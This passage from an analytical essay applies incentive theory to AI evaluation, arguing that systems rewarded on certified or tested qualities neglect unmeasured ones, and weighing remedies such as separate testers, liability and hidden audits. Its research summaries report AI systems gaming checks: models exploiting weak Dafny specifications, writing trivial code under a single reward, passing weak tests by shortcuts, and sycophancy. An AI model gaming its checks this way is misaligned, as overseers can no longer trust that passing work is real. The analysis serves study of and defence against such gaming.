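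The main model also leaves out spillovers, so effort on one quality never helps another. Wang and Huang conclude that links between qualities weaken the distortion without removing it. That is true of the total loss in most cases, but an individual unevaluated quality can gain. Suppose one kind of effort raises an evaluated and an unevaluated quality equally, while a second kind raises only another unevaluated quality. With true weights of 1, an evaluation weight of 2 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best plan puts 80% of the budget into the first kind of effort, and the system puts in 94%. The unevaluated quality that shares this effort ends up above its level under the best plan, while the other's share of the budget falls from 20% to 6%. Some of the nursing homes showed a similar split between clinical care and quality of life.

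### Predicting which qualities get too much

Wang and Huang hope developers will use the distortion index to find weaknesses before releasing a system. Corollary 1(b), that an evaluated quality receives more than its best share exactly when its index is above 1, is false as stated. In the table, the first quality has an index of 1.2 but receives 13% of the budget, below its best share of 33%.

The division of the budget depends only on how the weights compare with each other, so comparing the index with 1 is a mistake. The evaluation gives the first quality slightly more than its true weight but gives the second five times its true weight, and the second draws effort from the other two. The reverse error is also possible. With evaluation weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the first quality has an index of only 0.9 and receives 59% of the budget.

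The correct threshold follows from the same conditions as Proposition 1. If $\mu^*$ is what one more unit of budget adds to the sum the system maximises, and $\mu^{FB}$ is what it adds to the developer's sum under the best plan, then quality $i$ receives too much exactly when

$$D_i > \frac{\mu^*}{\mu^{FB}}.$$

In the table, the threshold is about 1.89. It always lies between the smallest and largest indices, so the quality with the highest index gets too much and the one with the lowest gets too little. To tell whether a quality in between gets too much or too little, a developer has to work out the whole allocation.

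Their explanation of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, partly holds. Human raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant error, so the evaluation gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy. Satisfaction will get too much effort if it has the highest index of all the qualities, but if the evaluation overrates length or formatting by more, the index of satisfaction alone does not determine whether it gets too much effort.

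Corollary 1(a), under which qualities with a higher index receive more effort, also holds only if the true weights are equal. For example, a quality with an index of 1 and a true weight of 3 receives more effort than one with an index of 1.2 and a true weight of 1.

### Adding tools

Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the system uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of the first is a suitable input for the second. If a fraction $\alpha$ of pairs interact in this way, then $T$ tools bring at least

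$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities. Wang and Huang assume that each quality costs some fixed minimum to evaluate. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers must then fall toward zero.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a hundred tools bring at least 595 qualities and a thousand bring at least 50,950. A developer who can evaluate five qualities per tool covers at most 84% of them with a hundred tools and at most 10% with a thousand.

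The arithmetic is right, but a general proof may avoid the fixed minimum cost. Suppose that every tool call passes through a small program that refuses to send private data outside the company. One proof about that program covers all 499,500 pairs of a thousand tools, and a new tool needs no new proof if its calls go through the same program. Each of Giraud and colleagues' proofs about the grid likewise covered every load pattern in its range at once. If each interacting pair raised two questions, one about privacy and one about whether the system passed on the right data, the proof would keep coverage near half however many tools the developer added. The second question would remain open, because nobody knows how to state "the right data" for all tools in one theorem. Wang and Huang mention formal verification as a case where evaluation might cover every quality, and call that unrealistic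 for general AI. They are probably right, but partial coverage can still stay well above zero.

They also reject judging a whole piece of work with one overall score, arguing that a single number covers only one quality. This conflicts with their own model, in which the system already maximises a single weighted sum. A score that gave every quality its true weight would produce the best allocation. The difficulty is building such a score, since somebody has to notice each quality to weight it correctly.

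The last part of the proposition, that distortion eventually exceeds any given level, assumes that distortion rises as coverage falls. Proposition 1 does not establish this, and the three-quality example contradicts it, since the output improved when the evaluation covered less. It is still plausible that agents with more tools neglect more. Wang and Huang reasonably propose testing this by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring qualities that nobody evaluates, but their paper reports no experiment.

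One conjecture is that a sufficiently capable system will produce work too complex for its evaluators to judge, which would reduce their coverage. A proof checker is less vulnerable to this problem than a human reader because it can check a long proof as reliably as a short one.

### What happens to attributes that nobody mentions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared reward functions to contracts, which rarely cover every situation because a complete contract would be impossible or too costly to write. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) then proved how bad the results of an incomplete objective can be.

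In their model people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective they give a robot includes only $J$ of them. Limited resources mean that raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and improve its score.

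They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and value the site at the sum of the four. The squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and the designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement. The total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls. If diversity and well-being can drop to zero, they do, and the total ends at about 14.1. A trial that stopped at the peak would have shown only the gains from the incomplete objective.

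The second theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss is unlimited. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. The loss is limited if every unmentioned attribute has a tolerable minimum, for example because a sensor's manufacturer has already calibrated it.

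This robot puts no care into anything unrewarded, so it corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the later model, where unevaluated qualities receive nothing. It also has no fixed stopping point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the developer can do better by revising the objective regularly, each time naming the attributes that bring the most value for the resources they use. In the website example, these are revenue and engagement at first, and the designers should stop or change the objective when all four attributes reach 5. This improvement is guaranteed only if the robot changes the world slowly and wastes nothing, and the developer can see every attribute that matters.

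A related result applies to world models, the mathematical models in which developers train and verify systems. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a system has a wide enough range of possible behaviours, two different world models will nearly always disagree about which behaviour is better in at least one pair. Training a controller in a slightly wrong model of the grid could therefore favour a behaviour that is worse on the real grid, though the theorem does not show how often training would find such a behaviour.

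### Models trained on a check

Few researchers have looked for the neglect that these theories predict. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve code written by language models and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they aimed to improve. Kadam also found reports of models that learned to write trivial code when reinforcement learning rewarded them on a single automated measure of quality.

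Finding a flaw that a check missed doesn't show that the check caused it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs of coding agents built on GPT-4o-mini. In 170 of them, the code passed the functional checks but had a confirmed security failure. Nobody trained the agents on these checks during the study, and they might have written equally insecure code without them.

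Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four language models on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem had an answer, so a response of "I don't know" was never rewarded. The researchers then gave the models questions that had no answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing. Training cut the rate at which models declined to answer these questions by 80% or more in some cases, usually leaving it at 2% or less.

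Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and rewarded the model for saying it did not know. Three of the four models now declined between 70% and 99% of unanswerable questions, including factual questions unlike anything in the training set. The fourth, a small model specialised in mathematics, still declined almost none of the unanswerable mathematical questions, but it declined 35% of the factual ones, up from 16% after the original training. On four test sets of ordinary problems, changes in accuracy ranged from a two-point gain to a five-point loss. On a fifth, which had only 40 questions, accuracy fell by three to ten points.

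This is effort shifting, but limited computation did not cause it, because declining to answer takes less computation than inventing an answer. The model has to do one or the other on each question, and training rewarded only answering. Changing a tenth of the training problems helped, but more computation would not have.

Formal proof checkers can also supply the reward in training. Systems that write proofs in the language Lean have reached the standard of top competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training that rewards them only for correct proofs. Their proofs can be extremely long. One solution to a 2025 Olympiad problem runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as its ordinary written version. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained another model to shorten such proofs while keeping them valid, and cut their length by 87%,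 57% and 49% on three sets of problems. Much of the length was therefore unnecessary, but they did not compare the proofs with what the same systems wrote before training, so it may partly reflect how the systems wrote from the start.

A more serious loss occurs when the checker approves a program that does not do the job. For his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a verifier checks each program against a written specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. For instance, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The verifier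 made no mistake in such cases, but the reward measured the wrong thing, which is the problem George Baker described in 1992.

After Tan removed the weak tasks and let the models revise their work using the verifier's feedback, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is not directly comparable to the earlier one, because both the tasks and the training changed, but it is more likely to reflect real skill.

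*Arctic-SWE* (2026) isolates the effect of the tests by training two versions of a model on the same 4,889 programming tasks. One version trained with the original tests, which let shortcuts through, and the other with tests strengthened to reject them. The version with the strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 training steps, while the other had scored no more than 55.5 by step 350.

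## Ways to keep care on what is not certified

A principal who wants more of some unmeasured work can reward its consequences or reduce what the agent earns from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress the second method because it works even when nobody can measure the neglected task. For example, an engineer gives up less by checking the sensors if other work pays less.

### A narrower proof

When work on the proof takes effort away from work on the sensors, the buyer should weaken the reward for the proof. If the certificate is pass-or-fail, that means asking for a less demanding proof.

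Suppose the team with 100 days can prove a narrower property in 40 days, such as one covering only the generators' own settings, and that this leaves a 1% annual risk in the part the full proof would cover. Spending the other 60 days on the sensors, the grid model and the screen brings the risk there down to 1.7%, for a total of 2.7%. The total was 3.3% with the full 70-day proof and 4% with no proof. The last 30 days of work on the full proof remove one percentage point of risk, while the same days spent on the sensors, the grid model and the screen remove 1.7.

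A buyer who drops the proof altogether is back at 4%. Asking for less proof also makes the sensors worse if proof work helps the engineers understand them, so the buyer should inspect the unproved part before using this remedy.

The audit laws in California and Illinois reward a good audit so modestly that there is not yet much to weaken.

### Limits on competing work

Employers often ban activities that they could in principle ration, such as personal phone calls, because a ban is easier to enforce. Holmstrom and Milgrom show when a ban is worthwhile. An hour at the main job is worth $p$ to the employer and earns the employee $\alpha$. Spending $t$ hours on a side activity takes $t$ hours from the main job and gives the employee a benefit $v(t)$, which grows more slowly as $t$ increases. The employee continues the activity until another hour of it is worth only $\alpha$. Allowing the activity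 is efficient only if $v(t)$ exceeds $pt$, the value of the lost work.

Suppose $p = 2$ and $v(t) = 6\sqrt t$. With a reward of 1.5 an hour, the employee spends 4 hours on the side activity, which is worth 12 and costs 8 in lost work, so the employer should allow it. With a reward of 0.5, the employee spends 36 hours on it, which is worth 36 and costs 72, so the employer should ban it. Only the pay for the main job has changed. Since noisy measurement leads to weak rewards, jobs whose results are hardest to measure should have the strictest rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this to explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

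For the grid controller, extra proof work competes with the sensor work, which is poorly measured. The grid company could reserve 50 of the 100 days for the model, the sensors and the screen, and forbid the team to use them for tightening bounds. The company can count the days but can't measure how carefully the team works, so a developer that profits mainly from the proof might fill the reserved days with its least experienced people.

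Such a rule also prevents some worthwhile proof work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can even be best to ban the more valuable of two activities, if people spend too long on it.

California's AB 1405 applies this remedy to auditors. Outsiders can hardly tell how carefully an auditor has looked, and the law bars auditors from seeking a job with the client during the audit. The law does not restrict how developers divide their staff's time.

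### Different people for proofs and assumptions

A principal can also stop the two tasks from competing for the same person's time. In the last part of their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers. Each worker finds an hour of work equally tiring whatever the task.

They first prove that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. If both workers' bonuses depend on the same noisy measure, both bear its risk. The employer can instead give each worker sole responsibility for some of the shared tasks, which leaves the total work unchanged and ties each worker's pay to fewer noisy measures.

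How tasks should be grouped into jobs depends on how a worker divides their time. Someone who can move freely between tasks will work on all of them only if an extra hour earns the same on each, so every task in a job needs equally strong rewards. If the measure of performance on one task is noisy, the employer must either expose the worker to a lot of risk on that task or weaken the rewards for the others.

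Suppose two workers share four tasks, two with a signal variance of 1 and two with a variance of 9, and $r = 1$. If each worker gets one task of each kind and a reward strength of 1, the risk premiums add up to 10. If one worker instead gets both precisely measured tasks with a reward strength of 1.2, and the other gets both noisy tasks with a reward strength of 0.8, the premiums fall to 7.2. The first worker then works somewhat harder and the second somewhat less. With the same unequal rewards but mixed jobs, the premiums would come to 10.4, so the gain comes from sorting the tasks.

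Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that one worker should do all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should do the rest. The first worker should have stronger rewards and more work. How to split the tasks depends on how noisy each task's signal is relative to how much it responds to effort, and on how much attention the task needs.

A proof is the extreme case of an easily measured task, while sensor work may produce no measurable signal at all. Suppose each of two engineers does 4 units of work on a flat salary and one more for each unit of bonus. If both do both jobs and earn a bonus of 1 for the proof, they put all 10 units into the proof. If one writes proofs for the bonus and the other checks assumptions on a flat salary, the proof gets 5 units and the assumptions get 4. The grid developer could therefore make a separate team responsible for the assumptions, with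 its own budget and no share in the bonus for the certificate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to sort tasks, since nobody can separate the speed of a piece of work from its quality. The model also leaves out the possibility that one task makes another easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in their processor model because they were trying to prove something about it, and a team that only checked assumptions might have missed it.

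Splitting the work between two teams within the developer also leaves its managers' incentives unchanged. They can staff the proof team generously and let the assumptions team shrink. To prevent this, the grid company would have either to hire a second firm to check the assumptions, or to fix the size of the assumptions team in the contract.

Sion and April tested a related separation with AI agents. One agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small web services and its own tests. A second copy, which had not seen the first one's conversation, wrote tests from the specification, then added more after reading the code. They ran both sets on versions of the services containing 46 deliberate faults. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the independent tests caught 95.4%. Most of the difference came from subtle rules that the builder had implemented correctly but never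 tested. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, did no better as verifier than the builder.

This supports using a separate tester, but not the incentive argument, because no reward had drawn the builder away from testing. The builder's finished programs were also correct in all 15 runs, so the second agent had no real failure to prevent. If its tests had decided whether a program could be released, they would have blocked correct programs in 14 of the 15 runs, or in 8 once Sion and April allowed for a defect in their own test software.

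The audit laws in Illinois and California separate the auditor from the developer, but neither makes anyone responsible for the assumptions while the system is being built.

### Making the developer bear the loss

Ownership can give someone a reason to do work that a contract can't reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a worker who divides time between producing output, which the employer can measure with some error, and looking after an asset, such as a machine or customer goodwill. Nobody can measure the change in the asset's value in time to base pay on it, but whoever owns the asset gains or loses when its value changes.

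If the employer owns the asset, a bonus for output draws all of the worker's time away from caring for the asset. If output and care both matter enough, the best contract is a fixed wage. If the worker owns the asset, the worker may use it too cautiously or spend too long improving it, so the best contract strongly rewards output.

Fast-food chains fit this pattern. Franchisees own their restaurants and pay the chain at most 10% of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent representatives otherwise. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out another possible explanation for the electronics finding, which is that an employer can stop its own staff from selling rivals'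 products.

For the grid controller, strict liability does the work of ownership. Let $\ell$ be the amount by which one more unit of sensor work lowers the damages the developer expects to pay. In the worked example, the marginal cost of sensor work then equals $\ell$ instead of zero, and sensor effort becomes

$$t_2 = \frac{b}{1+k} + \frac{\ell - k\alpha_1}{1-k^2}.$$

Liability of $\ell = k\alpha_1$ exactly cancels the shift of effort away from sensor work. With $k = 0.5$, $b = 3$ and a proof reward of 1, a liability of 0.5 keeps sensor work at 2 while proof work rises from 2 to 3. If a unit of either kind of work is worth 1 and the developer faces the full value of both, both efforts are 2.67 and the surplus is 10.67, compared with 10.17 under the best contract that rewards only the proof.

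The best proof reward also rises, from 0.5 without liability to 1 with it, so a buyer who can hold the developer fully liable has no reason to weaken that reward.

The same proposition implies that ownership by the worker becomes less attractive as the asset's value becomes more variable and the worker more averse to risk. Blackout losses are rare and enormous, which is the kind of risk a small company can least afford. In such cases the theory favors having the grid company build the controller with its own salaried engineers and pay no bonus for the proof.

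Bankruptcy weakens liability further. In the earlier example of a £50 million blackout, a developer that owns only £5 million gains at most £50,000 a year from sensor work worth £500,000 to the public.

Compulsory insurance can make money available for damages without restoring the developer's incentive to check the sensors. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium and covers the whole loss, a developer saves nothing by checking them. If it gives a discount for the certificate, it adds to the reward for the proof. Insurance encourages care on the sensors only if the insurer inspects them and sets the premium by what it finds. The developer can then earn up to the full £500,000. The insurer has a good reason to inspect, since it pays for the blackouts, but it may find the sensors as hard to judge as the grid company does.

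An insurer can also pay for precautions directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite an argument by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz for subsidising fire extinguishers in insured homes. A subsidised sensor audit would work the same way.

Harm that appears slowly is a problem for both liability and insurance. Suppose neglected sensors cause damage ten years later, the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, and it has a 5% chance of closing in any year. A pound of damages then counts as about 23 pence in its decision today. In the worked example, this shrinks a liability of 1 to 0.23. With a proof reward of 1, sensor work then falls to 1.64, compared with 1.33 under no liability. A bond that the developer deposits at delivery and gets back after some years would remove the risk that it has closed by the time the harm appears, but it would tie up the developer's money.

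The audit laws in California and Illinois do little here, so compensation still depends on ordinary liability law.

### Wider tests and hidden ones

The most direct remedy is to test the neglected quality too, as IIHS did when it added a passenger-side crash test. Testing more qualities also makes existing rewards safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a reward for one activity becomes less desirable the harder it is to measure other activities that compete for the agent's time. A grid company that starts auditing the sensors properly can therefore reward the proof more strongly. But every test costs money, and an auditor rarely has time to examine everything.

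An auditor who can check only part of the work has to decide whether to announce which part. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studied this choice for school examinations, using police patrols as a comparison. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, the fine for speeding is $100, and a driver gains $5 from each mile of speeding. If the patrols are hidden, the driver faces an expected fine of $10 for each mile of speeding and obeys the limit everywhere. If the police announce their positions, the driver obeys it only on those 10 miles.

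The result reverses for a driver who gains $15 a mile. Hidden patrols don't deter this driver, because the expected fine is still $10. Announced patrols at least stop the driver from speeding on the 10 miles they cover. Lazear concludes that incentives have to be concentrated when people find the desired behaviour burdensome. Students who find learning hard do better when they know exactly what the test requires, while those who learn easily do better with a vaguer standard.

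The police can also announce a stretch and patrol it at random. If they announce 66 miles, the expected fine there is just over $15 a mile, enough to deter the second driver from speeding on two thirds of the road.

Suppose the grid company's auditor can examine two of the ten assumptions behind the proof. If the developer knows which two, it has a reason to check only those. If it doesn't know, it will check all ten when a fifth of the penalty for a bad assumption exceeds the cost of checking one, and none otherwise. Secrecy therefore works better with a large supplier that has a valuable contract to lose. With a small developer that has little to lose and expensive checks to make, the auditor does better to announce in advance that it will examine the two assumptions that matter most.

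When school tests are predictable, teachers may shift their effort toward the topics that usually appear. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* examined mathematics and reading tests in three US states under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that held schools accountable for test results. Year after year, the tests favored some parts of the official curriculum and left out others. Students did better on questions about the parts that were tested often. This would be expected if teachers had learned the pattern, but the frequently tested topics may also be the ones any teacher would cover first.

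Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied the effects of keeping secret how much each part of the work will count. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to prepare every subject if they could not know which ones the examiners would choose.

In one model, an agent does two tasks that the principal can measure, and one is $\lambda$ times as hard for the agent as the other. Only the agent knows which. The principal wants both done, but cannot get every agent to work on both by publishing a linear pay scheme, or even by offering a choice of several, because some agents will always choose a scheme that lets them concentrate on the easier task. The principal can instead toss a coin after the work is finished to decide which task to reward more. An agent who dislikes risk then does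 some of both to insure against the result.

How well this works depends on the agent's risk aversion $r$. In the table, one task is 1.2 times as costly to the agent as the other, and the agent earns 1 per unit only on the task the coin selects.

| Risk aversion $r$ | Effort on the cheaper task | Effort on the costlier task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

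An agent who barely minds risk ignores the costlier task despite the coin. A very cautious one nearly balances the two.

Secrecy is not always better, because the principal has to compensate the agent for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent is not cautious enough to do both tasks, or if the principal does not much mind an unbalanced result. Secrecy is better when balance matters greatly to the principal and one of three conditions holds: the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, the agent is very averse to risk and the measurements are precise, or the errors in the two measurements are small or nearly identical. They also assume that the principal cannot split the job between two people, so secrecy is worth considering where separate teams are impractical.

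Their result helps little with proofs and sensors themselves, because everyone can see that the developer would rather do the proof, a large company is not very averse to the risk in one contract, and the result requires that the principal can measure both tasks. It fits better within the list of assumptions, where an auditor could check any item and the developer knows which ones are troublesome.

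Sion and April recommend a related kind of secrecy for AI coding agents. The builder sees an example of each failure but never the verifier's tests, so it cannot write code to fit them. Their study could not show a benefit, because the builder's programs passed the hidden tests anyway.

The yearly audit in Illinois is highly predictable because it follows the developer's own framework. California's agency has not yet set its criteria for auditors, so it could still ask them to choose some of what they examine without advance notice.

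### A published boundary and checked assumptions

Publishing the limits of a proof does not change what the developer earns from the proof, so publication alone does little to keep the developer from shifting effort toward what is proved. It does help with two related problems, in which customers think a proof covers more than it does or drop their own tests because they trust it.

Kobeissi sorts the failures he found at the edges of proofs into five types and proposes a lightweight audit to detect them. He also compared Cryspen with Amazon on practices including running the proofs automatically whenever the code changes. That practice matters because the documentation can be wrong, as libcrux's status table was. Cryspen started revising its documentation in February 2026, and Bhargavan advises anyone considering libcrux to ask its developers which guarantees to expect. That is sensible for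 a young library, but a regulator with hundreds of applicants needs a document it can check.

A buyer can also make checking the assumptions a condition of the certificate. In the worked example with $k = 0.5$ and $b = 3$, a certificate that requires 4 units of proof work costs the developer 1.5 to earn, and the developer does 1 unit of sensor work. Requiring 2 units of sensor work as well raises the cost to 2. A buyer whose prize is well above 2 does not need to raise the prize, and the developer's profit falls by 0.5. If a unit of proof work is worth 2 and a unit of sensor work 1, the surplus rises from 13.5 to 14.

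For the grid controller, the list would include the claims that loads stay between 60% and 100% of nominal, that the lines do not change, and that the sensors measure loads accurately. An inspector can test the load range against several winters of records, and the sensors by comparing a sample of them with calibrated instruments. The claim about the lines is false whenever a line trips, so the certificate would have to state what the controller does then.

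The list is the weak point because it gives the developer a reason to check the assumptions on it but not any that are missing, and the assumptions nobody has noticed are the most likely to be missing. Sion and April propose that a person approve, before any code exists, a document stating what the builder must demonstrate, and that the final report have a heading for what nobody verified. They did not test these documents, but their agents did look for gaps in the specifications. Agents that wrote tests before seeing the code raised at least one open question in about nine out of ten runs, but no agent in any run asked whether an administrator may read other people's documents, an obvious question for a service that stores private files.

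Someone other than the developer should therefore be able to add to the list. Operators know which sensors fail in cold weather, and investigators of past blackouts know which alarms failed. As the list grows, the certificate will cost more, so the grid company will have to decide which items to check every year and which to check at random.

AB 1405's rules on what auditors must report come closest to this remedy. For a controller with a partial proof, a stronger rule would require the developer to publish the proof's assumptions with the certificate, and would suspend the certificate when an inspector finds that one of them no longer holds.
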